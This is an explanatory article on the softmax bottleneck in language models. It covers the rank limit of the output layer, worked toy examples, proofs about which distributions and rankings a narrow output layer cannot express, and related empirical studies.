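# The softmax bottleneck as a source of systematic error in language models' next-token probabilities

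## How a language model produces next-token probabilities

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots and coding assistants generate text by drawing a piece according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In almost all such models, the last step turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into a list of a hundred thousand or more probabilities. Because the vector is so much shorter than the list, this step cannot produce some lists, whatever the vector contains. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. It is one of several possible causes of the errors in probabilities that recur from one language model to the next.

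### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into token numbers and back. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial, gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 50,257 possible tokens, whose tokenizer converts "Hello world" into 15496 and 995. A model's vocabulary size, V, is the number of different tokens it can output. The context of a prediction is the tokens that precede it.

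The main body of the network, now usually a Transformer, computes a hidden state h from the context. This is a vector of d numbers, where d is the hidden size, and the context affects the prediction only through these numbers. The output matrix W has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, called its logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the corresponding number in h and adds up the products. The logits for all tokens together are z = Wh. Papers also call W the LM head, the unembedding or the softmax matrix.

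Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p̂ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here p̂ (p-hat) is the model distribution, the list of V probabilities that the model outputs. Every token gets a probability above zero, because an exponential is always positive. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them, because the common factor cancels. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, use this second property when they subtract the same vector from every row of W before compressing the matrix. The subtraction doesn't change the uncompressed model's predictions.

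Yang and colleagues described this design for recurrent networks. Transformers have since largely replaced those networks, but *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the same formula as today's standard.

### A model with three tokens

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model with three tokens and a hidden size of 1 to illustrate how W restricts the output. In a made-up example of such a model, the context is "She poured a cup of" and the whole vocabulary is "tea", "coffee" and "soup". Because the hidden size is 1, the output matrix W is a single column, here 2, 1 and 0. The network computes h = 1 for this context.

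| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Model probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| soup | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing by that gives the last column.

A different context would produce a different h, which would change all three probabilities together. At h = 0 each token has a probability of one third; at h = 2 tea rises to 0.867 and soup falls to 0.016. For every h, the ratio of tea's probability to coffee's equals the ratio of coffee's to soup's, because both pairs of logits differ by h. No value of h can therefore produce tea 0.600, coffee 0.375 and soup 0.025, a reasonable distribution for the contents of a cup. In that distribution tea is 1.6 times as likely as coffee, and coffee is 15 times as likely as soup. A second number in the hidden state, with suitable rows in W,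 would solve the problem, since two numbers are enough to set the two ratios independently.

### How wide real models are

In real models, hidden states have thousands of numbers, but vocabularies are far larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper, gives the 8-billion-parameter model a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000. A configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists the same hidden size but a vocabulary of 128,256. The extra 256 are special tokens, such as the markers for the beginning and end of a text, according to a reply in a thread HV-Khurdula opened there about the same mismatch in a smaller Llama model. The larger vocabulary size is the relevant one here, so d/V is about 3.2%.

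For 2026, Kadav and colleagues list the dimensions of several small models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, gives those of six open ones. Kimi K3 is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, yet its hidden size is 7,168, according to Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*. The card rounds the vocabulary size to 160,000, but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives the exact figure.

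| Model | Year | d | V | d/V | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 2022 | 4,096 | 50,272 | 8.1% | Kadav and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 4,096 | 128,256 | 3.2% | Hugging Face |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 | 2,560 | 262,144 | 1.0% | Kadav and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2026 | 2,560 | 248,320 | 1.0% | Kadav and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 4,096 | 250,624 | 1.6% | *K2-Horizon* |
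| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 6,144 | 250,624 | 2.5% | *K2-Horizon* |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | 163,840 | 4.4% | SemiAnalysis |

Three of these models have a hidden size of 4,096, and among them the ratio falls from 8.1% to 1.6% solely because the vocabulary is larger. The size of the rest of the network affects the ratio less than one might expect. Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many parameters as K2-Horizon 7B, but its hidden state is less than twice as long. Llama 3 405B is one exception, with a hidden size of 16,384 and a ratio of nearly 13%.

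One reason to keep d small is to limit computation. W has V × d entries, and the computer has to go through all of them for every token it generates. In Qwen3.5 4B, that is 636 million entries, close to 16% of the model's nominal size.

The errors may be small even when the ratio is low, because a few thousand numbers may suffice if the probabilities of real text follow simple enough patterns.

### What training aims at

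During training, a program runs the model over text and computes a loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy model, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41 if the text continues with "tea" and 2.41 if it continues with "soup". The average loss is called the cross-entropy. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

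Suppose "She poured a cup of" occurs 200 times in the training data, followed 120 times by "tea", 75 times by "coffee" and 5 times by "soup". Dividing by 200 gives 0.600, 0.375 and 0.025. These frequencies are the empirical next-token distribution for that context. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) points out that a model with no limits on what it can output would reproduce them exactly, because they minimize cross-entropy. The cross-entropy for a context has two parts. The first is the entropy of the frequencies themselves, here 0.767, which no model can change. The second is a penalty that is zero when the model matches the frequencies and positive otherwise. An unlimited model could bring this penalty to zero in every context separately.

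The toy model lacks this freedom. Its best hidden state for these frequencies is h = 1.00, with a loss of 0.833. Moving h to 0.8 or 1.2 raises the loss to about 0.84. So with this W, the model assigns soup a probability of 9.0%, compared with 2.5% in the data, and further training of h won't help. Training also adjusts W, which could change to fit these frequencies perfectly if this were the only context. But the model uses the same W in every context, so a change that improves its predictions in one may worsen them in another.

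### Two measures of error

The penalty in the loss has a name of its own, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target distribution p and a model distribution q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

With the frequencies as p and the toy model's probabilities as q, the KL divergence is 0.066 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the gap between 0.833 and 0.767. Swapping p and q gives 0.080, so the order matters. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if q is zero for a token whose probability under p is above zero.

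Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance between the same two distributions is 0.130. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Here the largest difference is for the set containing only "coffee", which has probability 0.375 in one distribution and 0.245 in the other.

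An error that matters a lot in use may raise the loss only slightly. Suppose a model's probabilities are correct except that it takes 5% of the probability from each plausible token and spreads it over thousands of tokens that never follow. The total variation distance is then 0.05 and the KL divergence 0.051 nats. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, has an average loss of about 2.5 nats on Wikipedia text according to Kadav and colleagues' measurements, so an extra 0.05 would be easy to overlook. But sampling from the model would produce a token that never follows one time in twenty, which is why programs often discard the least likely tokens before sampling (truncation sampling).

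### What counts as the right answer

Frequencies in the training data are a good target for short, common contexts but a poor one for long contexts, most of which occur only once. One of Izzo's examples is the phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", which occurs once in the training data of Pythia, a family of research models. Its empirical next-token distribution therefore assigns all the probability to the one token that followed. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model spreads its probability over many continuations, which seems reasonable, yet the total variation distance between the two distributions rounds to 1.00.

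The better target is the true distribution, p*, which is the next-token distribution of the process that produced the text. Researchers write the rules of an artificial language, so they know its p* exactly. For natural text, Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not entirely clear what "true" means, so they use the distribution from which internet text is implicitly drawn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to p* for natural text.

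The two groups also differ on whether a token's true probability can be zero. Yang and colleagues assume that every token has some positive probability in every context, to allow for mistakes and the flexibility of language. Finlayson and colleagues allow true probabilities of zero, and their argument is about distinguishing those tokens from the rest. A softmax probability can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so if some tokens have a true probability of zero, every model gives those tokens too much probability, however large its hidden size.

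Some newer training data is synthetic, including about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pre-training data. Where language models wrote or rewrote the text, the process that p* describes includes those models and any errors their output layers caused.

Comparing a model with p* makes most sense for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The training stages that usually follow have other aims. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the outcome of a task and training favours whatever scored well. After such training, a difference between the model's probabilities and the frequencies of ordinary text may be intentional.

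### Random error, systematic error and three readings

Two training runs with the same design and data differ in their random starting weights and the order of the texts, so they end with somewhat different probabilities. If "soup" gets 0.07 in one run and 0.11 in another, and averages 0.09 over many runs, the scatter around 0.09 is random error. The gap between 0.09 and the true probability of 0.025 is systematic error, which averaging more runs does not remove.

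Izzo compared repeated runs of Pythia models in this way, with the empirical next-token distribution as the target. For the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the runs differed more from each other on average than from the data. For the two larger models, the runs differed more from the data, so chance in training accounts for less of the error as models grow. The rest of the error could come from the corpus, the training method or the architecture, since all the runs share these and any of them could produce the same error every time.

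A recurring error in a base model might be noise. The corpus is a finite sample, so it contains chance irregularities that affect every training run, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If these cause the error, more data and longer training should shrink it, and there is no reason to expect much of a pattern in it.

Someone who reads a lot of a model's output may instead see its errors as signs of a stable character, such as a lasting tendency towards blander or gloomier continuations than the training text contains. If that is right, the errors should depend on meaning. They should recur when the same situation is described in different words, and they should affect tokens with similar meanings in similar ways.

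Alternatively, the error may come from limits on what the architecture can represent, as with the excess probability on "soup". Unlimited data would not fix such an error, but a longer hidden state might, even with the rest of the network unchanged. Which tokens get too much or too little probability would depend on their rows in W. Training tends to give similar rows to tokens with similar uses, so the error could affect those tokens in similar ways and easily be mistaken for part of the model's character.

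The output layer is also only one part of the architecture. The network below it may fail to compute the best available hidden state, though even that failure could originate in the output layer. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the narrow layer hampers training as well, because the corrections for V logits have to pass back through only d numbers. This leaves open how much of the observed error the output layer causes.

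## Proofs of what the output layer cannot express

The toy model for "She poured a cup of" fails because a single number has to set two ratios. Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this limit for any hidden size by considering all contexts together.

### The rank theorem

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of lists from which one can build all its rows by multiplying lists by numbers and adding the results. A table with a thousand rows has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of the same list. The table that matters here is the log-probability matrix, with one row per context and one column per token. In the toy model, where W is (2, 1, 0), three contexts with hidden states 0, 1 and 2 give these rows:

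| h | log p̂ (tea) | log p̂ (coffee) | log p̂ (soup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.099 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| 1 | −0.408 | −1.408 | −2.408 |
| 2 | −0.143 | −2.143 | −4.143 |

The last row is twice the middle row minus 0.612 times the top row, so the rank is 2. Adding contexts would not raise the rank, because any other h also gives a row that is a combination of the top two. The distribution that the toy model could not produce (0.600, 0.375, 0.025) has logarithms −0.511, −0.981 and −3.689. No combination of the rows gives these values, because coffee's entry in every combination is halfway between the other two.

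The general proof works the same way. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of all the contexts. The table of logits is then HWᵀ, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped). Each row of this table is a sum of the d columns of W, weighted by the numbers in that context's hidden state. Since every row combines the same d columns, the table has rank at most d, however many contexts there are.

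Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p̂ᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The subtracted term varies between contexts but is the same for every token within a context, so each row of log-probabilities is a row of logits plus some multiple of the list (1, 1, …, 1). Each row of logits is already a combination of d lists, and this adds one more, so the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1.

Let A be the log-probability matrix of the true distribution. If a model matched p* in every context, its own matrix would equal A, and A would have rank at most d + 1. So if A has a higher rank, the model is wrong in at least one context. The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes H, so a deeper network or longer training can't remove the error. The argument also covers a language with infinitely many contexts, since one can apply it to a finite subset of them.

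Yang and colleagues also proved a converse, that a sufficiently flexible network can match the language perfectly if d is at least the lowest rank among the logit matrices that reproduce p* exactly. These matrices are A with any constant added to each row, so their ranks differ from A's by at most 1.

*Sigsoftmax* (Kanai et al., 2018) traces the limit to the exponential function. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so apart from the shared constant, the log-probabilities are the logits, which are linear in h. An output function whose logarithm is not linear can escape the limit, as can a mixture of softmaxes, which averages probabilities after the exponential. The paper also shows that a bias term in the output layer can raise the limit by 1, and that if W has rank below d, that rank replaces d in the limit.

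Finlayson and colleagues observed this limit in GPT-2 XL. They ran the model on web text and estimated the rank of its log-probability matrix as they added contexts. The estimate stopped growing at 1,600, the model's hidden size.

### The high-rank hypothesis

How much this matters depends on the rank of A for natural language, which nobody can compute without knowing p*. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the rank is high, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size, and acknowledged that this is difficult or impossible to prove.

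Yang and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that natural language is high-rank. First, it depends heavily on context. For example, "Korea" is a likely word after "north" in an article on international politics, but not in a textbook on US domestic history. Second, low rank would mean that people could create all meanings by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ones, and Yang and colleagues found no concept in linguistics or cognitive science that corresponds to such a set. Third, their mixture of softmaxes predicted text better than ordinary models did.

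The argument from context seems weak, because even a model with a hidden size of 1 can vary its predictions a lot. *Sketching Transformed Matrices with Applications to Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes a square matrix in which each row consists of the powers 1, α, α², α³ and so on of a number α that differs from row to row. This matrix has full rank, but its logarithm has rank 1, since each row of the logarithm is log α times (0, 1, 2, 3, …). A model with a hidden size of 1 and W = (0, 1, 2, 3, …) would output the original matrix with each row scaled to add up to 1. Varied probabilities are thus compatible with a very simple log-probability matrix. In another example from the same paper, taking logarithms instead doubles the rank.

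The argument about basic meanings has become somewhat weaker as models have grown. A hidden size of a few hundred was normal in 2017, but Llama 3 405B has a hidden size of 16,384, and it is less clear that so many patterns would be too few.

Also, changing every entry of a low-rank table by a tiny random amount almost always gives it full rank. A could therefore have the highest possible rank and still be so close to a table of rank d + 1 that the difference would have no practical effect. Izzo found something like this when a low-rank table fitted the training frequencies of about 84,000 contexts much better than trained models did. So even a proof of the hypothesis would show that errors exist but not that they are large.

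Other proofs show how much a narrow output layer can express. Godey and Artzi proved that, for any vocabulary size, a hidden size of 2 is enough for some W and hidden states to give the most likely token in a context its correct probability to any desired precision. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) studied distributions that divide all the probability equally among k tokens. They proved that, for vocabularies of at least 2k + 2 tokens, a single W can express all such distributions to any desired precision if and only if d is at least 2k.

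The proof of the "if" half assigns each token a different number t and the row (t, t², …, tᵈ). The token's logit is then a polynomial in t, with the entries of h as coefficients. For a chosen set of k tokens, the proof takes the product of (t − s)² over the numbers s in the set and multiplies it by a large negative number. The result is zero at the chosen tokens and very negative at all others. It has degree 2k, so 2k coefficients are enough. Adding a second polynomial of degree k − 1 can set the relative probabilities of the chosen tokens to any values.

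With d = 4,096, this covers every choice of up to 2,048 tokens. But the result is for the best possible W, and the construction needs extremely precise hidden states. Zucchet and colleagues proved a more robust version that uses a W with random rows and tolerates small errors in h, and it requires d to be larger by a factor of order log(V/k). Training may not find a W that works for either version, because W must also suit the hidden states the network learns to compute.

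### Fixed relations between tokens

For a given W, one can write the limit as a set of equations that hold in every context. Take any list u of V numbers that add up to zero and for which Wᵀu = 0. Multiply each token's log-probability by its entry in u and add up the products:

Σᵢ uᵢ log p̂ᵢ = (Wᵀu)·h − (Σᵢ uᵢ) log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = 0

Both terms are zero for every h. In the toy model, u = (1, −2, 1) qualifies and gives log p̂(tea) − 2 log p̂(coffee) + log p̂(soup) = 0, or equivalently p̂(tea) · p̂(soup) = p̂(coffee)². This is the equality of ratios that kept the model from producing a reasonable distribution for the contents of a cup.

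The vector u has V entries and must satisfy d + 1 conditions, one for each column of W and one for the sum. If no condition follows from the others, that leaves V − 1 − d independent choices of u. The toy model has one, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 − 1 − 4,096 = 124,159, and Kimi K3 has 156,671.

A single equation of this kind may involve thousands of tokens, so it rarely has an obvious meaning, but some of its consequences are easier to picture. A hidden state h with 4,096 numbers is usually enough to set the relative probabilities of any 4,097 tokens freely, because that takes 4,096 ratios. Those ratios then determine h, which determines the probabilities of the remaining 124,159 tokens. If some of those tokens are absurd in context, the model can't lower their probabilities without disturbing the ones it has got right.

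The equations depend only on W, not on the prompt, so outsiders can detect them. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used them to extract information from commercial models accessible only through an API. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the queries cost less than $1,000. The same approach can reveal a model's hidden size and detect certain kinds of updates.

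### The final normalization layer

So far h could be any list of d numbers, but in nearly all current models a normalization layer fixes its length just before the output matrix. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. Learned scaling factors and W then stretch and rotate the sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes the possible logits as the solutions of V − d linear equations and one quadratic equation for the ellipsoid. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which adds one more linear equation.

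Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first adjusted each model's outputs to satisfy the other models' linear equations, so that only the ellipsoids distinguished the models. Each model's outputs were still closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other model's, by several orders of magnitude.

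Normalization fixes the length of h. This is only one equation, compared with 124,159, but it prevents the model from making a distribution sharper by lengthening h or flatter by shortening it. With a fixed length, each logit has a maximum and a minimum, which depend on the token's row in W. Every token therefore has a minimum probability that holds in every context.

Models seem to regain part of this freedom by giving up some dimensions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the singular values of W in GPT-2 Small, which measure how strongly W responds to different directions of the hidden state. The model has a hidden size of 768, but the values drop almost to zero at around the 755th. Some neurons in the last layer write almost only to the directions with near-zero values. This has little direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens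 the hidden state before normalization. Normalization then shrinks the components in all other directions, which flattens the distribution.

With about a dozen spare directions, the part of the hidden state that affects the logits can have any length up to a maximum. Normalization then acts more like a limit on sharpness than an exact equation. The spare directions also make the effective hidden size slightly smaller than the nominal one. Khilar reports that an attack that estimates hidden sizes from outputs found 757 for this model.

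### The best available fit

When p* is out of reach, training should find the closest distribution that the model can produce, with cross-entropy as the measure of closeness. Finlayson and colleagues derived a condition that this distribution satisfies. For a single context with W held constant, the loss as a function of h is

L(h) = −Σᵢ p*ᵢ (Wh)ᵢ + log Σⱼ exp((Wh)ⱼ)

Its slope with respect to h is Wᵀp̂ − Wᵀp*. The function is convex (bowl-shaped), so wherever the slope is zero, the loss is at its lowest. The best fit therefore satisfies the matching condition:

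Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*

In Wᵀp* = Wᵀp̂, each side is an average of the tokens' rows in W, weighted by their probabilities. The model distribution p̂ has the right average row but can otherwise be badly wrong. The error p* − p̂ satisfies Wᵀ(p* − p̂) = 0, and its entries add up to zero because both distributions add up to 1. The error is therefore one of the lists u from the fixed relations, and with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B it can point in 124,159 independent directions.

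Godey and Artzi point out that Wᵀ removes such an error from the training signal, so the network below the output layer receives no correction for it.

Many distributions can satisfy the matching condition for the same p*. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, proved that the lowest achievable loss equals the highest entropy among them. The best fit is the most spread-out of these distributions, so if h is optimal, a narrow output layer can only make distributions too flat. A larger d adds conditions, which lowers the highest possible entropy and therefore the minimum loss.

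Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the matching condition with three tokens, a hidden size of 1 and W = (0.55, 0.71, 0.29). Token 1's entry lies between the other two, at 0.619 of the way from token 3's to token 2's. Its probability is therefore always a weighted geometric mean of theirs:

p̂₁ = p̂₂^0.619 × p̂₃^0.381

Suppose that token 1 never occurs in some context and that the true distribution is (0, 0.70, 0.30). The average row is then 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.584. Finlayson and colleagues use h = 2.55, which gives about (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). The exact optimum is close to that, at h = 2.49:

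| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Best fit (h = 2.49) | 0.332 | 0.495 | 0.174 |
| A sharper alternative (h = 10) | 0.166 | 0.822 | 0.012 |

A token that never occurs gets a third of the probability. Raising h to 10 would halve this excess, but token 3 would fall from 17% to 1%, although its true probability is 30%. The loss would rise from 1.02 to 1.46 nats. The entropy of the true distribution is 0.61 nats, so even the best fit, with a loss of 1.02 nats, is about 0.41 nats worse than a perfect model.

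The model's output also barely constrains token 1's true probability. If the true distribution were (0.79, 0.21, 0), the average row would again be 0.584, and the best fit would be the same. An observer who knows W and p̂ can only narrow p* down to a line of candidates, along which token 1's probability ranges from 0% to 79%. But in some cases every candidate gives a particular token a positive probability, and Finlayson and colleagues based a sampling method on this fact.

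Real models satisfy the matching condition only approximately, because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum and the network can't set each context's hidden state independently. Normalization also fixes the hidden state's length, so the state can't move in every direction. The condition then needs to hold only for the movements that remain possible, unless spare dimensions like those in GPT-2 Small make the others possible too.

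Training W also constrains the errors. In a model that uses W only for its output, the product of a token's error and the hidden state, averaged over all contexts weighted by frequency, is zero at the minimum of the training loss. If the output layer has a bias term, or if the hidden states have a constant component, the average of the error alone is also zero. So a fully trained model with a narrow output layer may overestimate a token in many contexts, but it has to underestimate the same token in others.

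### Why errors should collect in the tail

An error as large as the one in the three-token model would be obvious in a chatbot. Larger models have far more freedom, however, and minimizing the loss favors using it to fit the likely tokens. In the KL divergence, the penalty for underestimating a token by a given factor is proportional to its true probability. Halving the probability of a token that should have 50% adds 0.35 nats, while halving that of a token that should have 0.001% adds 0.000007. Overestimating a token increases the loss only by taking probability from other tokens.

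With a few thousand numbers in the hidden state, a model can get the probabilities of the plausible tokens approximately right in most contexts. The probabilities of the other tokens then follow from the fixed relations, and as long as they are all small, errors in them barely affect the loss. A large model's errors are therefore probably mostly among low-probability tokens, though this argument about where training leads is plausible but unproven. These errors can still matter, because many tiny excesses can add up to a noticeable share of the sampled tokens.

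A well-known bound seems to measure the damage but gives a misleading picture of it. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared differences between A and any table of rank d + 1 add up to at least

σ²_{d+2} + σ²_{d+3} + … + σ²_V

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of A in descending order. (A is a sum of V tables of rank 1, and the singular values are their sizes.) Finlayson and colleagues use this formula to show that a language of high rank makes some error in the log-probabilities unavoidable.

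The problem with squared error in log-probabilities is that it gives every token the same weight. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a hundred million to a token that should have one in a million. The squared error is 21. For a token that should have 50% but gets 25%, it is 0.48. The rare token's squared error is 44 times as large, but its direct contribution to the KL divergence is about 75,000 times smaller. Ganea and colleagues also object that the measure emphasizes the tail rather than the likely tokens. And if any true probability is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the squared error is infinite for every model and can't be used to compare them.

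The bound can therefore be large even when the loss is negligible. To find the loss that a given hidden size makes unavoidable, one has to minimize cross-entropy jointly over W and the hidden states of all contexts. This minimum depends on the text, so it cannot be calculated without data.

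## Which distributions are out of reach in practice

The fixed relations exclude most possible distributions over a large vocabulary, but nearly all of the excluded distributions would be useless for predicting text. The relations matter more if they also exclude ordinary predictions, such as a rare word that is certain in its context or an even split between two words. Several groups have looked for such cases.

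Geometrically, each token's row of W is a point in d-dimensional space. The hidden state h defines a direction, and a token's logit is how far its point lies along that direction, multiplied by the length of h. The most likely token is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction.

### Tokens that can never rank first

In the toy model with W = (2, 1, 0), the three points lie on a line, with coffee between tea and soup. Tea is the most likely token when h is positive and soup is when h is negative, so coffee is never more likely than both. Its probability peaks at one third, when h = 0 and all three tokens are equally likely. Even after "He only drinks coffee, so she poured a cup of", the model could not give coffee a probability above one third.

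*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves a version of this for any hidden size. The result uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If a token's point lies inside the hull of the other tokens' points, that token can never be the sole most likely one, because its point is a weighted average of other tokens' points. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, and an average can't exceed the largest of its inputs.

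This also caps the token's probability. Some other token is always at least as likely, so the cap is at most 50%, and it's often much lower. If the token's point is the plain average of k others, its probability is the geometric mean of theirs. A geometric mean is never above the ordinary mean, so the token's probability is at most 1/(k + 1). For coffee, k is 2, so the cap is 1/3.

Rare tokens are the most likely to have points inside the hull, because their rows tend to be short, which puts their points near the middle. Demeter and colleagues give the example of "America" after "the United States of". If the point for "America" were inside the hull, the model couldn't give it a high probability even after that phrase.

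To see whether this happens, they trained recurrent networks on WikiText-2, a small corpus of Wikipedia articles, some with an ordinary output layer (AWD-LSTM) and some with a mixture of softmaxes. They then recorded the highest probability each token received anywhere in the training text. The last two columns below are averages over the 500 highest-scoring tokens in each group.

| Model | d | Tokens found inside the hull | Highest probability, inside the hull | Highest probability, random tokens |
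|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 8.1% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 31.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 43.3% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 22.9% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 50.5% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 51.4% |

The ordinary models assigned almost no probability to the interior tokens. A trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous two, assigned them 12.5% to 20.7%, so the training text contained contexts where these tokens had a substantial chance of coming next.

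Improving the predictions for interior tokens barely reduced the overall loss. Demeter and colleagues blended some of the trigram model's predictions into those of the mixture model with d = 100, in contexts likely to precede an interior token. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on the interior tokens of the test text. On the whole test text it fell from 67.4 to 67.0, which is a drop of about 0.006 nats in average loss.

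The method for finding interior tokens is a weakness. Exact methods were too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate one. In a ten-dimensional check, it missed about a third of the interior points and made almost no false identifications, but they couldn't check it at 200 dimensions. Some of the 500 tokens behind the 40.0% in the last row were probably not inside the hull. Averaging several softmaxes can't lift an interior token above 50%, apart from a small effect of bias terms, and it seems unlikely that 500 interior tokens would come so close to that cap.

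Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximation with an exact test. Token t can rank first if some h satisfies

(wₜ − wᵢ)·h + (bₜ − bᵢ) > 0

for every other token i, where w is a token's row and b its bias term, if the model has one. A linear program either finds such an h or proves that none exists. Because this is slow, a quicker search goes first. It starts with h equal to the token's own row. If another token wins, the search reflects h across the boundary where the two tie, so that t now beats that rival, and it repeats this up to 2,500 times. Only the tokens that still haven't won go to the linear program.

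Grivas and colleagues ran the test on 150 public models. In all 7 language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, every token could rank first. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models with a hidden size of 512. They had 427 different unreachable tokens, mostly single characters and garbled strings. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and a Russian one meaning "preliminary". Both came from quirks of the tokenizer, and the models could write the same words with other tokens.

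The number of dimensions explains much of the difference from the small networks of 2020. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular. If W had the same dimensions as in Llama 3.1 8B but random rows, the largest cosine between a given row and any other would be about 0.07. Setting h to a token's own row would then make that token the most probable, provided its row was at least about 7% as long as its rivals' rows. In simulations by Grivas and colleagues with 10,000 random rows, no tokens were unreachable once d reached about 30.

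The 13 translation models show that trained rows are not random, but chance in training still affects them a lot. For three Chinese–English models that differed only in their random seed, the quick search failed on 8, 3 and 366 tokens. The linear program showed that all of these tokens could rank first. But Grivas and colleagues suspect that tokens that are hard for a search to reach are also hard for a network to learn to produce. Such an error would vary between training runs, so it would count partly as random error.

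Normalization doesn't change these results much. Without bias terms, the ranking of tokens depends only on the direction of h, which RMSNorm doesn't restrict.

A model that can rank every token first may still be unable to produce most orders of the tokens. Grivas and colleagues point out that with four tokens and two dimensions, a model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders. As the direction of h turns through a full circle, each pair of tokens changes places twice, so V tokens in two dimensions have at most V(V − 1) orders. For ten tokens, that is at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

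### Two likely words with others between them

The lost orders may include some in which two particular words take the top two places. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) uses a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first. It breaks off at "the jester decided on the", so the next word should be "woman" or "king".

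In many models, the points for king, queen, woman and man form something close to a parallelogram. The reason is that contexts which favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" by a similar factor. King and woman are at opposite corners, as are queen and man. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so the midpoint between king and woman is also the midpoint between queen and man. For every h, therefore,

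z(king) + z(woman) = z(queen) + z(man)

and after the softmax

p̂(king) · p̂(woman) = p̂(queen) · p̂(man)

This is another fixed relation, and it prevents the two plausible words, "king" and "woman", from both being more likely than the two implausible ones, "queen" and "man". If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, neither can have more than 25%, because "queen" and "man" together must have at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together. In general, the square roots of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" can add up to at most 1, so a model that gives "king" 50% can give "woman" no more than 8.6%. This limit does not apply to words at neighbouring corners, so "king" and "queen" can both be likely while "woman" and "man" are not.

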